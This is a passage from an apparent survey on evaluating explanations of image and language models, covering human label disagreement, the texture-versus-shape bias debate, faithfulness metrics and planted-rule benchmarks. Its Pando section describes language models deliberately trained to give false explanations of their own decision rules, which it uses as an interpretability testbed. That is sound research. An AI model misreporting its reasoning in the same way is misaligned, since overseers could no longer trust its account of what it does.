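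Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, deliberately produced pictures that people disagree about. They used an image generator to make handwritten digits that a neural network found equally likely to be, for example, a 3 or a 7, or that two networks classified differently. People then named each digit, choosing from all ten. The researchers excluded 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, which left 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures. People gave differing answers to more than half the pictures. One digit looks like a 3 to some people and a 5 to others, and a natural image from the same project looks like a cat to some and a bird to others.

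These disagreements are partly predictable. Wei and colleagues first tuned networks on the whole group's answers, which raised their accuracy at predicting people's answers by about 20%. Tuning them again for a particular person added about 5%, with the largest gain on the pictures that divided people most. Individual tuning improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 participants. If the disagreements were only careless clicks, knowing a person's other answers wouldn't help. Some of the gain may come from answering habits, such as favoring one digit when in doubt, but the differences between people are still stable enough for a network to learn.

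When 60% of people call a picture a cat, no single answer can agree with more than 60% of them. On such pictures, a network that always gives the majority answer would score 100% against majority labels but 60% against individual people's answers, so its score means little until we know how often people agree with one another.

Researchers also need enough answers per picture to notice disagreement. The digit study has about six per picture. If 20% of people would read a picture as a 5, there is a 26% chance that none of the six will, and everyone will seem to agree on the picture.

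Small alterations to a picture can also change people's answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design changes to photographs that were much smaller than the usual difference between two photographs. Participants saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. They picked the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with a standard network had no such effect. Gaziv and colleagues also tried to make pictures that would divide answers evenly between two chosen categories, and these often combined recognisable features of both. A boundary measured on one morph may therefore not hold for another that looks much the same, so evaluators need to show people exactly the pictures that the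 network received.

### When texture and shape conflict

The best-known comparison of people and networks on pictures with no correct label is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Its pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, rather than morphing gradually between the two. They resemble the corners of the dog–cat grid where the coat belongs to the other animal. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their analysis of a picture from small patches.

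The researchers made 1,280 such pictures by style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. Ten people saw every picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 categories. The instructions said "There is no right or wrong answer", so the experiment measured which cue people used rather than how often they were correct.

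Geirhos and colleagues measured shape bias as the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, which is the Inception-V1 network in Perturber. Training ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, raised its share to 81%. In two control experiments with new participants, people told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the original participants had, and people told to go by texture still chose the shape quite often. The researchers concluded that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture and people mainly by shape.

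Several recent studies dispute this conclusion. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainted pictures contain the texture in the background as well as on the object, so a network gets more texture than shape. The "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. The control experiments used the same icons, so they don't settle whether this happened.

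Some direct evidence supports the objection about the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test on conflict pictures with texture left only on the object. Removing the background texture raised the shape scores of standard networks about as much as training them on repainted pictures did, so a network's shape score can rise a lot without any change to the network.

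Burgert and colleagues used ordinary photographs instead of images with conflicting cues, weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. This avoids the labelling problem, because the original labels still apply. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. Larger squares mostly disturb the overall outline, and smaller ones also break up local parts such as an ear. Twenty people answered using written category names and a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

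| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 squares shuffled | 6 × 6 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when the squares were shuffled, but far less when smoothing reduced the texture. A network that relied mainly on texture should cope well with shuffling, which leaves the texture inside each square intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. They acknowledge that no alteration isolates one property perfectly. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds false edges between the squares, which could mislead a network for reasons unrelated to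 shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape-bias score. Because the score is a ratio, a network that recognises the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. When the researchers let CNNs use their full list of classes on the original conflict pictures, the networks named the shape's class 4% of the time, the texture's 21% of the time, and neither about three-quarters of the time. Restricting the list to a few categories hides this, since a network whose first choice is "rabbit" and second choice is "cat" then counts as having answered "cat". The duck–rabbit study has the same weakness.

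The human results in the 2018 comparison also look less secure. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in pictures from the old test and from a new one. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the old pictures, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People who can't identify a texture will answer with the shape whether or not they prefer it. This may also partly explain why participants in the 2018 control experiment kept choosing shapes after the researchers had told them to go by texture.

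ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test but 0.49, or almost no preference, on the replacement, which presents clear shapes and clear textures separately. Kim and colleagues validated the replacement partly by checking that training methods expected to increase shape preference did so. But this is weak evidence, because nobody has independently measured the true preference. Recognising a texture on its own is also a different task from choosing between a texture and a conflicting shape, so the two figures could differ even if both tests worked perfectly.

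Researchers still use conflict pictures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly follow texture on them, while networks trained with language guidance shift towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) finds a similar shift with another training method but, citing the recent criticism, describes it as a change of preference, not proof that the network relies less on texture. What Sietzen and colleagues saw in Perturber is also better described as a preference. Their network followed the coat when coat and outline disagreed, but that doesn't show how much it uses the outline in an ordinary photograph, where the two agree.

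## Scoring explanations without a known correct explanation

Although people can label a morphed picture, they don't know what a network computed, so they can't supply the correct explanation of its answer. Evaluators usually change the features marked as important in an explanation, run the network again and check whether the output changes as expected. The test needs no label, so it works on a picture halfway between a dog and a cat.

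A common test for heat maps over pixels is the deletion curve. The evaluator removes pixels by overwriting them, starting with those the heat map ranks as most important, and plots the probability of the explained class as the pixels disappear. If the heat map identifies the pixels that matter, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), for example, overwrites pixels with the average colour of the data set and computes nine different scores for each attribution method.

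### Three scores and a reversal

Let s(x) be the network's score for the output the evaluator wants to explain, such as the probability of "dog" for picture x. The evaluator uses the score for that same class on altered versions of the picture, even if the network's top answer changes.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced a score that treats an attribution as a prediction. Let φ be the list of importance values and I the list of amounts that the evaluator subtracts from the features. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, which is each importance value multiplied by the change in its feature, all added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over many changes:

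infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Lower infidelity is better. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, proposed two other scores. Their explanations select part of the input, such as a few sentences of a film review, without giving it importance values. If R is the selected part, the scores are:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

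Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the model sees only the selected part, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model sees everything except that part, so higher is better.

Suppose a network's dog score is 0.8 if a picture contains at least one dog's ear, plus 0.15 if it contains a dog's muzzle. The left ear is feature 1, the right ear is feature 2 and the muzzle is feature 3. A picture with all three scores 0.95.

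| Explanation | Score with only these features | Score without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| {1, 2} | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| {1, 3} | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |

Explanation {1} is better than {3} on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness. One ear is nearly enough for the full score, but the network doesn't need it because the other ear is still there. Allowing two features doesn't remove the conflict, since {1, 3} is better on sufficiency and {1, 2} on comprehensiveness. An explanation that names all three features scores best on both, but it doesn't show which features matter. Evaluators therefore need to compare explanations of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues also average their scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of the words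 to the top 50%.

Infidelity can even rank two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which changes the evaluator makes. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, removing either ear leaves the score unchanged and removing the muzzle lowers it by 0.15. The attribution (0, 0, 0.15) then has an infidelity of zero, and the muzzle looks like the only feature that matters. If the evaluator removes two features at a time, the score falls by 0.8 without the ears and by 0.15 without the muzzle and either ear. The attribution that predicts these falls exactly is (0.4, 0.4, −0.25), so the ears look important and the muzzle appears to count against "dog".

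*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of change to the input. The evaluator's choice of changes may therefore determine which method scores best.

### Different questions or bad measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different attribution first for the same prediction. Their example uses a model with four features and three attributions. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the disagreement doesn't depend on strange model behavior.

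They argue that every such score combines three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgments into a single number. For infidelity, these are the distribution of changes, the squared error and the average. Another score, faithfulness correlation, replaces random sets of features and correlates the resulting falls in output with those the attribution implies. Multiplying every importance value by ten leaves this correlation unchanged but can greatly increase infidelity. That matters if anyone reads the values as amounts rather than only as relative importance.

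Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to describe the model accurately doesn't settle these choices, because an explanation doesn't fully state its claim. A highlighted ear could mean that the network needs the ear, that the ear alone is enough, or that the ear adds a certain amount to the score. In the example above, "the network needs the left ear" is false, but "the left ear is nearly enough" is true. People can check the claim once they decide how to interpret the explanation.

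Shanklin and colleagues use the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants to show how a practical setting can narrow the choices. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history, and reporting the largest contributors as the reasons for refusal. The evaluator must first choose the reference profile, and Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the approval threshold because the notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and should help the applicant qualify. The bank's method allows this, but its published illustration uses a more generally favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

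The setting gives less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this, but it would miss cases where an applicant has two factors and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one then changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The two ears in the earlier example have the same structure.

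An older view is that the scores disagree because some of them are poor measures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed reliability tests from psychology. They made maps for a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, using four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without using the network. They checked whether each score ranked the five kinds of map consistently from image to image. The highest consistency was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable.

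The score also depended on the order of deletion. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, the overall ranking of the methods was the opposite of the one they got by removing the least important first. Shanklin and colleagues can explain this as a difference between two claims. Removing the most important pixels first tests whether the network depends on the highlighted pixels, and removing the least important first tests whether it can do without the rest. Rankings can also vary between images without any error, because one method may really be better on frogs and another on trucks.

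Other results are harder to explain as differences in purpose. Overwriting pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method scored best, although the question was the same. The edge detector scored best when the least important pixels were overwritten first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because it gives low importance to large areas of even colour, which contain little information to remove. The network may indeed not need those areas. But the edge detector would produce the same map for any other network, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a method has detected anything about the network.

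Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and warn that their results show what can happen, not how scores behave in general. Both accounts of disagreement are probably right in some cases. Evaluators should state the claim they want to test, then check that irrelevant details, such as the replacement colour, don't change the result.

### Deletion creates unnatural inputs

Overwriting pixels can change the output for reasons unrelated to the pixels' importance. A photograph with hundreds of grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail on it for that reason alone.

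In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same proportion overwritten reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was evidently still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

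In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the evaluator overwrites the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important in every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the method found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall much further than it does when random pixels are overwritten.

Hooker and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held up until the 12 uninformative features were gone. On real images, three popular methods, including simple gradient maps, did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine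 many noisy estimates, did much better.

Retraining has its own drawback, because the explanations describe the original network rather than the retrained ones. Suppose a network relies only on the left ear. If the evaluator removes the left ear from every picture, a new network can learn to use the right ear and remain accurate, which makes the left ear look unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing several levels of deletion, so that accuracy falls once all the redundant features are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a data set.

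Even a disappointing ROAR result can be hard to interpret. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), deleting the features ranked most important reduced accuracy about as much as deleting those ranked less important. The attribution methods may have failed, or the remaining features may have been able to make up for nearly any that were deleted. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the retrained networks can also learn from the deletion itself, because their accuracy depends on how much information about the class the altered data still contain. For instance, a network can learn to recognize a dog from a dog-shaped hole in the picture.

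ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method and level of deletion on each of three data sets. More importantly for morphs, ROAR can't score the explanation of a single unlabeled picture, because it measures accuracy, which requires correct labels, and evaluates a method over a whole data set.

Another option is to look for a better replacement than grey. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using replacements that included flat colours, added noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking from deletion curves changed greatly with the replacement, which can happen even with very simple models. Suppose a model's output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b looks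 more important. But shifting a by a small amount changes the output three times as much as shifting b by the same amount, so a then looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, replacing features with zero and adding random noise favour different attribution methods.

Insertion curves gave much more stable rankings, but they start from a picture made entirely of replacement pixels, and Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from stages at which the pictures were still very unnatural. Among the replacements they tested, those that removed more information also made the pictures less natural. They designed a new replacement for each network by generating an image that produces almost no activity in one of the network's last layers. This reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. A more modest precaution is to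 repeat the test with more than one replacement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does.

Text has the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that standard tests may remove different amounts of information for different attribution methods, and proposes a correction. Developers can also get high scores by making a model respond differently to unnatural inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) does this by adding a detector that recognises texts with parts missing. On questions about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one kind of explanation from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing how well the model did the task. The score for explanations that picked words at random rose from 0.05 to 0.65. A high score can therefore depend more on how a model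 treats damaged text than on the explanation.

### AXE: scoring with real cases only

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score called AXE that uses neither altered inputs nor a reference explanation. They designed it around three principles:

- Local contextualization: the score should not always favour the same explanation for every input.
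- Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation for every model. Comparing a heat map with the region that a person has marked as the dog breaks this principle, because the region stays the same whichever network someone wants to explain.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not change when the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs. The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.

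AXE is based on the idea that the features that matter to a model should make its output predictable. To score the explanation of one case, the evaluator keeps only the n features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the k cases in the data set that are most similar on those features, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the original case. The overall score is the share of cases for which the prediction matches the model's output. The score doesn't depend on whether the model's outputs are themselves correct.

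In one example, four attribution methods gave conflicting explanations of a network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. With the top four features and five neighbours, the explanations scored 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. A score of 0.4 means only two of the five most similar patients received the same prediction.

Rawal and colleagues also tested whether AXE could detect misleading explanations. They used models that made decisions about credit or crime solely from a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. Two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, query a model on artificial inputs. These models responded differently to such inputs, which made LIME and SHAP attribute the decisions to a harmless feature. A good score should rate explanations that identify the protected characteristic above those that identify the harmless feature.

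AXE did so in all ten settings. A score based on how much the output changes after perturbing the most important feature failed in three settings, and one based on perturbing unimportant features failed in seven. This supports the argument for using only real cases, because the same trick can make both an attribution method and a test that relies on artificial inputs give wrong results. But the task suits AXE well, because each model used a single feature, so its output was easy to predict from that feature alone.

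Explanations that named the decoys scored between 0.68 and 0.77 even though the models ignored the decoys on real data, which shows a weakness in the scoring. A feature that a model ignores can still predict the model's output if it correlates with a feature the model uses, or if one output is much more common than the other. For example, if 75% of applicants get the same decision, always guessing that decision is right 75% of the time.

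Suppose a lender's model uses income and ignores mortgage size, but the two rise together almost perfectly among its customers. AXE would give nearly the same score to an explanation that names either one. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict the model's decisions for similar customers, but not for a regulator who needs to know which input the model uses. The earlier dispute over whether a model "uses" an input that cancels out across real cases was also about what an explanation should claim. Using AXE means accepting that an explanation should identify the inputs that predict the model's decisions on real data.

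Rawal and colleagues limit AXE to tables of data, models with two possible outputs and attributions for single cases. The evaluator also has to choose n and k. Averaging over all values of n avoids the first choice, and the results were broadly similar for the values of k they tried. The method doesn't transfer easily to pixels. The pixel that falls on a dog's ear in one photograph may fall on grass in the next, so pictures that match on a few pixels may have nothing meaningful in common.

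The settings of a 3D scene might work better as features. An evaluator could render every combination of shape and texture, record the network's answer to each picture and apply AXE to the resulting table. Because every shape would appear with every texture, neither feature could score well just by being correlated with the other. If the network relies mostly on the animal's coat texture, as the one in Perturber did, an explanation that names texture should score higher than one that names shape. This would test explanations that name the animal's properties, but not heat maps.

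### Which output to explain along a morph

All these scores need a definite output to explain, and evaluators usually choose the class that the network predicts. On a morph between a dog and a cat, the predicted class changes at the decision boundary. The evaluator then explains "dog" on one side and "cat" on the other, so the explanations can reverse even if the network treats the pictures almost identically.

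Suppose a network classifies pictures as either "dog" or "cat", and is given one with a dog's ears and a largely cat-like coat. Just before the boundary, the ears raise the dog logit relative to the cat logit by 2.0 and the coat lowers it by 1.9. The net difference of 0.1 gives "dog" a probability of 0.52. Just after the boundary, the ears contribute 1.9 and the coat 2.0, so "cat" has a probability of 0.52. The table shows the comprehensiveness of an explanation that names only the ears or only the coat, assuming that removing a feature also removes its contribution.

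| Explained class | Position | Ears | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Before the boundary ("dog") | 0.39 | −0.36 |
| Predicted class | After the boundary ("cat") | −0.36 | 0.39 |
| "Dog" throughout | Before the boundary | 0.39 | −0.36 |
| "Dog" throughout | After the boundary | 0.36 | −0.39 |

If the evaluator explains whichever class the network predicts, the ears change from the better explanation to the worse one. A reader could easily conclude that the network had stopped using the ears and started using the coat. If the evaluator explains "dog" throughout, the scores barely change, which matches the small change in the network. The evaluator therefore has to fix the explained class before comparing explanations along the morph. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly advise checking that two attribution methods explain the same numerical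 output before comparing them.

In a network with 1,000 classes, the output to fix is the total probability of all the dog breeds, not that of a single breed. Even this total can fall for reasons unrelated to cats. Suppose dogs and cats each have a total probability of 0.45, and other classes share the remaining 0.10. If removing the animal's outline lowers every dog and cat logit by 3, each total falls to about 0.15. The outline is important for "dog" but doesn't affect the choice between dog and cat.

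To explain that choice, the evaluator can use the contrast between the two totals:

C(x) = ln(P_dogs(x) / P_cats(x))

C is positive when the network favours dogs, negative when it favours cats and zero at the boundary. It doesn't depend on the logits of any other class. Some attribution methods, such as *GANMEX*, already produce attributions for one class against another. The right version depends on whether the evaluator wants to answer "why a dog?" or "why a dog and not a cat?", but the evaluator has to choose one and use it for the whole morph.

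Some scores can also mislead near the boundary. In the two-class example, C is 0.1 just before the boundary. Keeping only the ears raises it to 2.0, so their sufficiency is 0.1 − 2.0 = −1.9. Naming both the ears and the coat gives a sufficiency of 0. Lower is better, so an explanation that omits the evidence for "cat" beats one that reports the nearly balanced evidence for both classes. Infidelity avoids this problem because it allows negative importance values. An attribution of 2.0 to the ears and −1.9 to the coat exactly predicts the effect of removing either or both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* mentions another measure, the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. Near the boundary, almost any small deletion might do that, so the result could depend more on the picture's position on the morph than on the quality of the explanation.

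The evaluator can also use a morph to replace features with those of the other animal instead of grey pixels. For example, they can give the dog the cat's coat and keep its shape, or change the shape and keep the coat, then measure the change in C. The other animal is a suitable reference for explaining why the network favours one class over the other, much as an approved applicant is for explaining a refusal. The edited image shows a complete animal, but a rendered dog with a cat's coat may still be unlike the training images if the network was trained on photographs.

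## Tests built so that the correct explanation is known

When the correct explanation is unavailable, an evaluator can create a test with a known one by designing a model, its training data or both so that only certain features can matter. A decision rule deliberately built into the model is a planted rule. An attribution method should identify the features in that rule.

Researchers plant a known rule in a network in two main ways. They can set the network's weights by hand, which fixes exactly what it computes, or train it on data designed so that only one feature predicts the label. Training gives a more realistic network, but the network may learn something other than the intended rule.

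### Objects pasted on scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) designed the training data for an early benchmark, known as BIM or BAM. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total, each with two correct labels. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

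Every object appeared equally often in every scene, so the object could not help the scene network identify the scene. To check that this had worked, Yang and Kim removed the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%, while the object network's was still 93.1%.

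An attribution method should therefore give a pasted dog more importance in the object network than in the scene network. Yang and Kim's main score measures how much more. It uses both networks because a method that gave every pixel zero importance would do well on the scene network alone. Grad-CAM scored highest among the heat-map methods. Guided backpropagation, which tends to highlight edges, gave similar maps for both networks.

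A second score uses only the scene network and checks whether the dog gets less importance than the piece of scene it covers. The plain gradient did well on this score but poorly on the first, so even with a planted rule, the ranking of methods depends on what the evaluator measures. The benchmark also gives only relative answers. It establishes that the dog matters more to one network than to the other, but not how much importance any pixel should get.

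### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, so they know the whole calculation. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others, as a recent dose of fever medicine can make a normal temperature uninformative.

Another network is a classifier in which some inputs add the same amount to every class's logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an attribution method should give these inputs no importance. DeepLIFT, a widely used method, had an average error of 62.9 on this test, while every other method had an error of zero. Lee and colleagues traced the error to the software library Captum, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong situation. When they corrected this, DeepLIFT's error fell to zero.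 On a trained network for the same task, the uncorrected version had an error of only 0.002, so a test without the handmade network could easily have missed the fault.

Lee and colleagues derive their correct values by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and recording how the output changes. If either of two inputs is enough for a "yes", as with the dog's ears in the earlier example, the evaluator still has to decide whether each gets no credit or half the credit. Rules that depend on a single feature avoid this problem.

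### When the model learns something else

A trained model may not follow a rule planted in its training data. Lee and colleagues also made pictures of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, which show how far a model can depart from such a rule. Every foreground appeared equally often with every background in a balanced set, while some foregrounds appeared more often with particular backgrounds in an imbalanced set. A small convolutional network reached an average accuracy of 86% on the balanced set and 93% on the imbalanced one, but the share of importance that DeepLIFT assigned to the foreground fell from 94% to 52%.

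The network apparently reached its higher accuracy by using the background. An evaluator who assumed that the foreground was the correct explanation would have given DeepLIFT a lower score for reporting this. For a vision transformer, which compares patches from across the whole picture, DeepLIFT assigned only 71% of the importance to the foreground, even with balanced data. Either the transformer used the background or DeepLIFT was wrong about it. DeepLIFT's maps can't show which, but swapping the backgrounds and measuring the change in output could.

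*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) first checks whether language models follow a planted rule, and then scores explanations. The rules are instructions in the prompt, such as to classify a medical note as urgent if it contains the code word "saffron". Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 85% to 96% of cases overall. But for longer words that contain a code word, such as "velvetwood" when the code word is "velvet", they gave the intended answer only 28% to 31% of the time. An explanation that highlights "velvetwood" could therefore be right about the model even though it contradicts the intended rule.

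*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates the logic that generated a data set from what a fitted model learned. Its method labels how each feature acts in a prediction, for instance alone or only in combination with others. On fitted models, the labels agreed with the generating logic in 95% of cases, which suggests that models usually learn the intended rule in simple settings. When a label disagrees with the generating logic, the evaluator can't tell from the label alone whether the method made a mistake or the model learned a different rule.

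*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* avoids this problem by measuring the correct answer on the trained model itself. It builds on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds in which the combination of parts, such as beaks and wings, determines the class. To find how important the wings are to a network, the evaluator redraws the bird without them and records how far the network's score falls. The training data include birds with missing parts, so removing the wings doesn't create an unnatural input, as cutting grey holes in a photograph does. The measurement is valid even if the network often misclassifies the birds.

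The framework applies the same idea to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables. On the silhouettes, none of the six attribution methods scored above 0.38 for similarity to the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the framework measures a table feature's importance by lowering it by a hundredth of its range. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in the input, so the method and the reference are almost the same calculation. DeepLIFT and two other methods that compare the input with zero scored between 0.60 and 0.64, perhaps because that comparison measures something other than the effect of a small change.

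### Rules trained into language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that look inside a language model help to predict its decisions. They trained 720 versions of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, each to follow its own randomly drawn decision tree. Every input lists ten fields, and each tree uses between one and four of them. In one scenario the fields describe a car and the model decides whether to buy it. The other two scenarios concern choosing films and violating a safety policy. A tree might answer "yes" if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that were right on more than 95% of validation cases.

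Language models can also describe their own rules, so a tool may look useful only because nobody asked the model. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to explain their true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to describe a false rule based on other fields. To get an explanation, they started the model's answer with its decision and the word "because" and let the model continue.

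An AI agent made the predictions. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from ten inputs, the model's decisions on them and, in most conditions, one other source of information about the same inputs. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with 240 models in each column.

| Information besides the ten examples | Models trained to give no explanation | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models trained to explain falsely |
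|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching and the gradient both estimate how much each field contributes to the choice between "yes" and "no". The logit lens translates a model's internal activations into words. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, each meant to be understandable on its own, and circuit tracing maps how such features affect one another.

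A truthful explanation from the model helped more than any tool, and a false one was slightly worse than no help. Relevance patching improved predictions by 3.7 to 6.4 percentage points. The last three tools in the table gave no reliable benefit. An automated search through 78 variants of the agent added only one or two points to the relevance patching result.

These accuracy figures understate how much relevance patching helped the agent identify the right fields. Zhong and colleagues also scored whether the agent's inferred rule named those fields, with 100 as a perfect score. For models that gave no explanation, the agent scored 78.4 with relevance patching and 61.6 with the examples alone. For trees with four fields, the scores were 56.7 and 34.0, but prediction accuracy differed less, at 60.8% and 57.2%. Even an agent that has identified the right fields can't easily work out the tree's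 exact thresholds from ten examples.

The other tools' scores seem to have reflected what the input contained rather than what the model used. In the car models, whether a field was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, and which field it was accounted for 3%. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%.

Relevance patching may help partly because it makes up for the agent's weak reasoning. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples predicted 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of decisions in the three conditions without looking inside the models. For models with false explanations, that is nearly the same accuracy as with the best tool. The program had an advantage because it searched only for trees and the rule was a tree, but its results show that a tool's apparent value depends on how well the predictor uses the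 examples it already has.

### Networks with nothing to find

Evaluators can also run a tool on an untrained network. If the tool still returns a convincing explanation, a convincing explanation of a trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers had not corrected for running many statistical tests. The paper points out that attribution, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

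Its own experiments use probes. A probe is a simple model trained to read some property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, did much better than guessing at this task. The researchers then reset BERT's weights to random values 100 times and trained new probes on each random network. They calculated:

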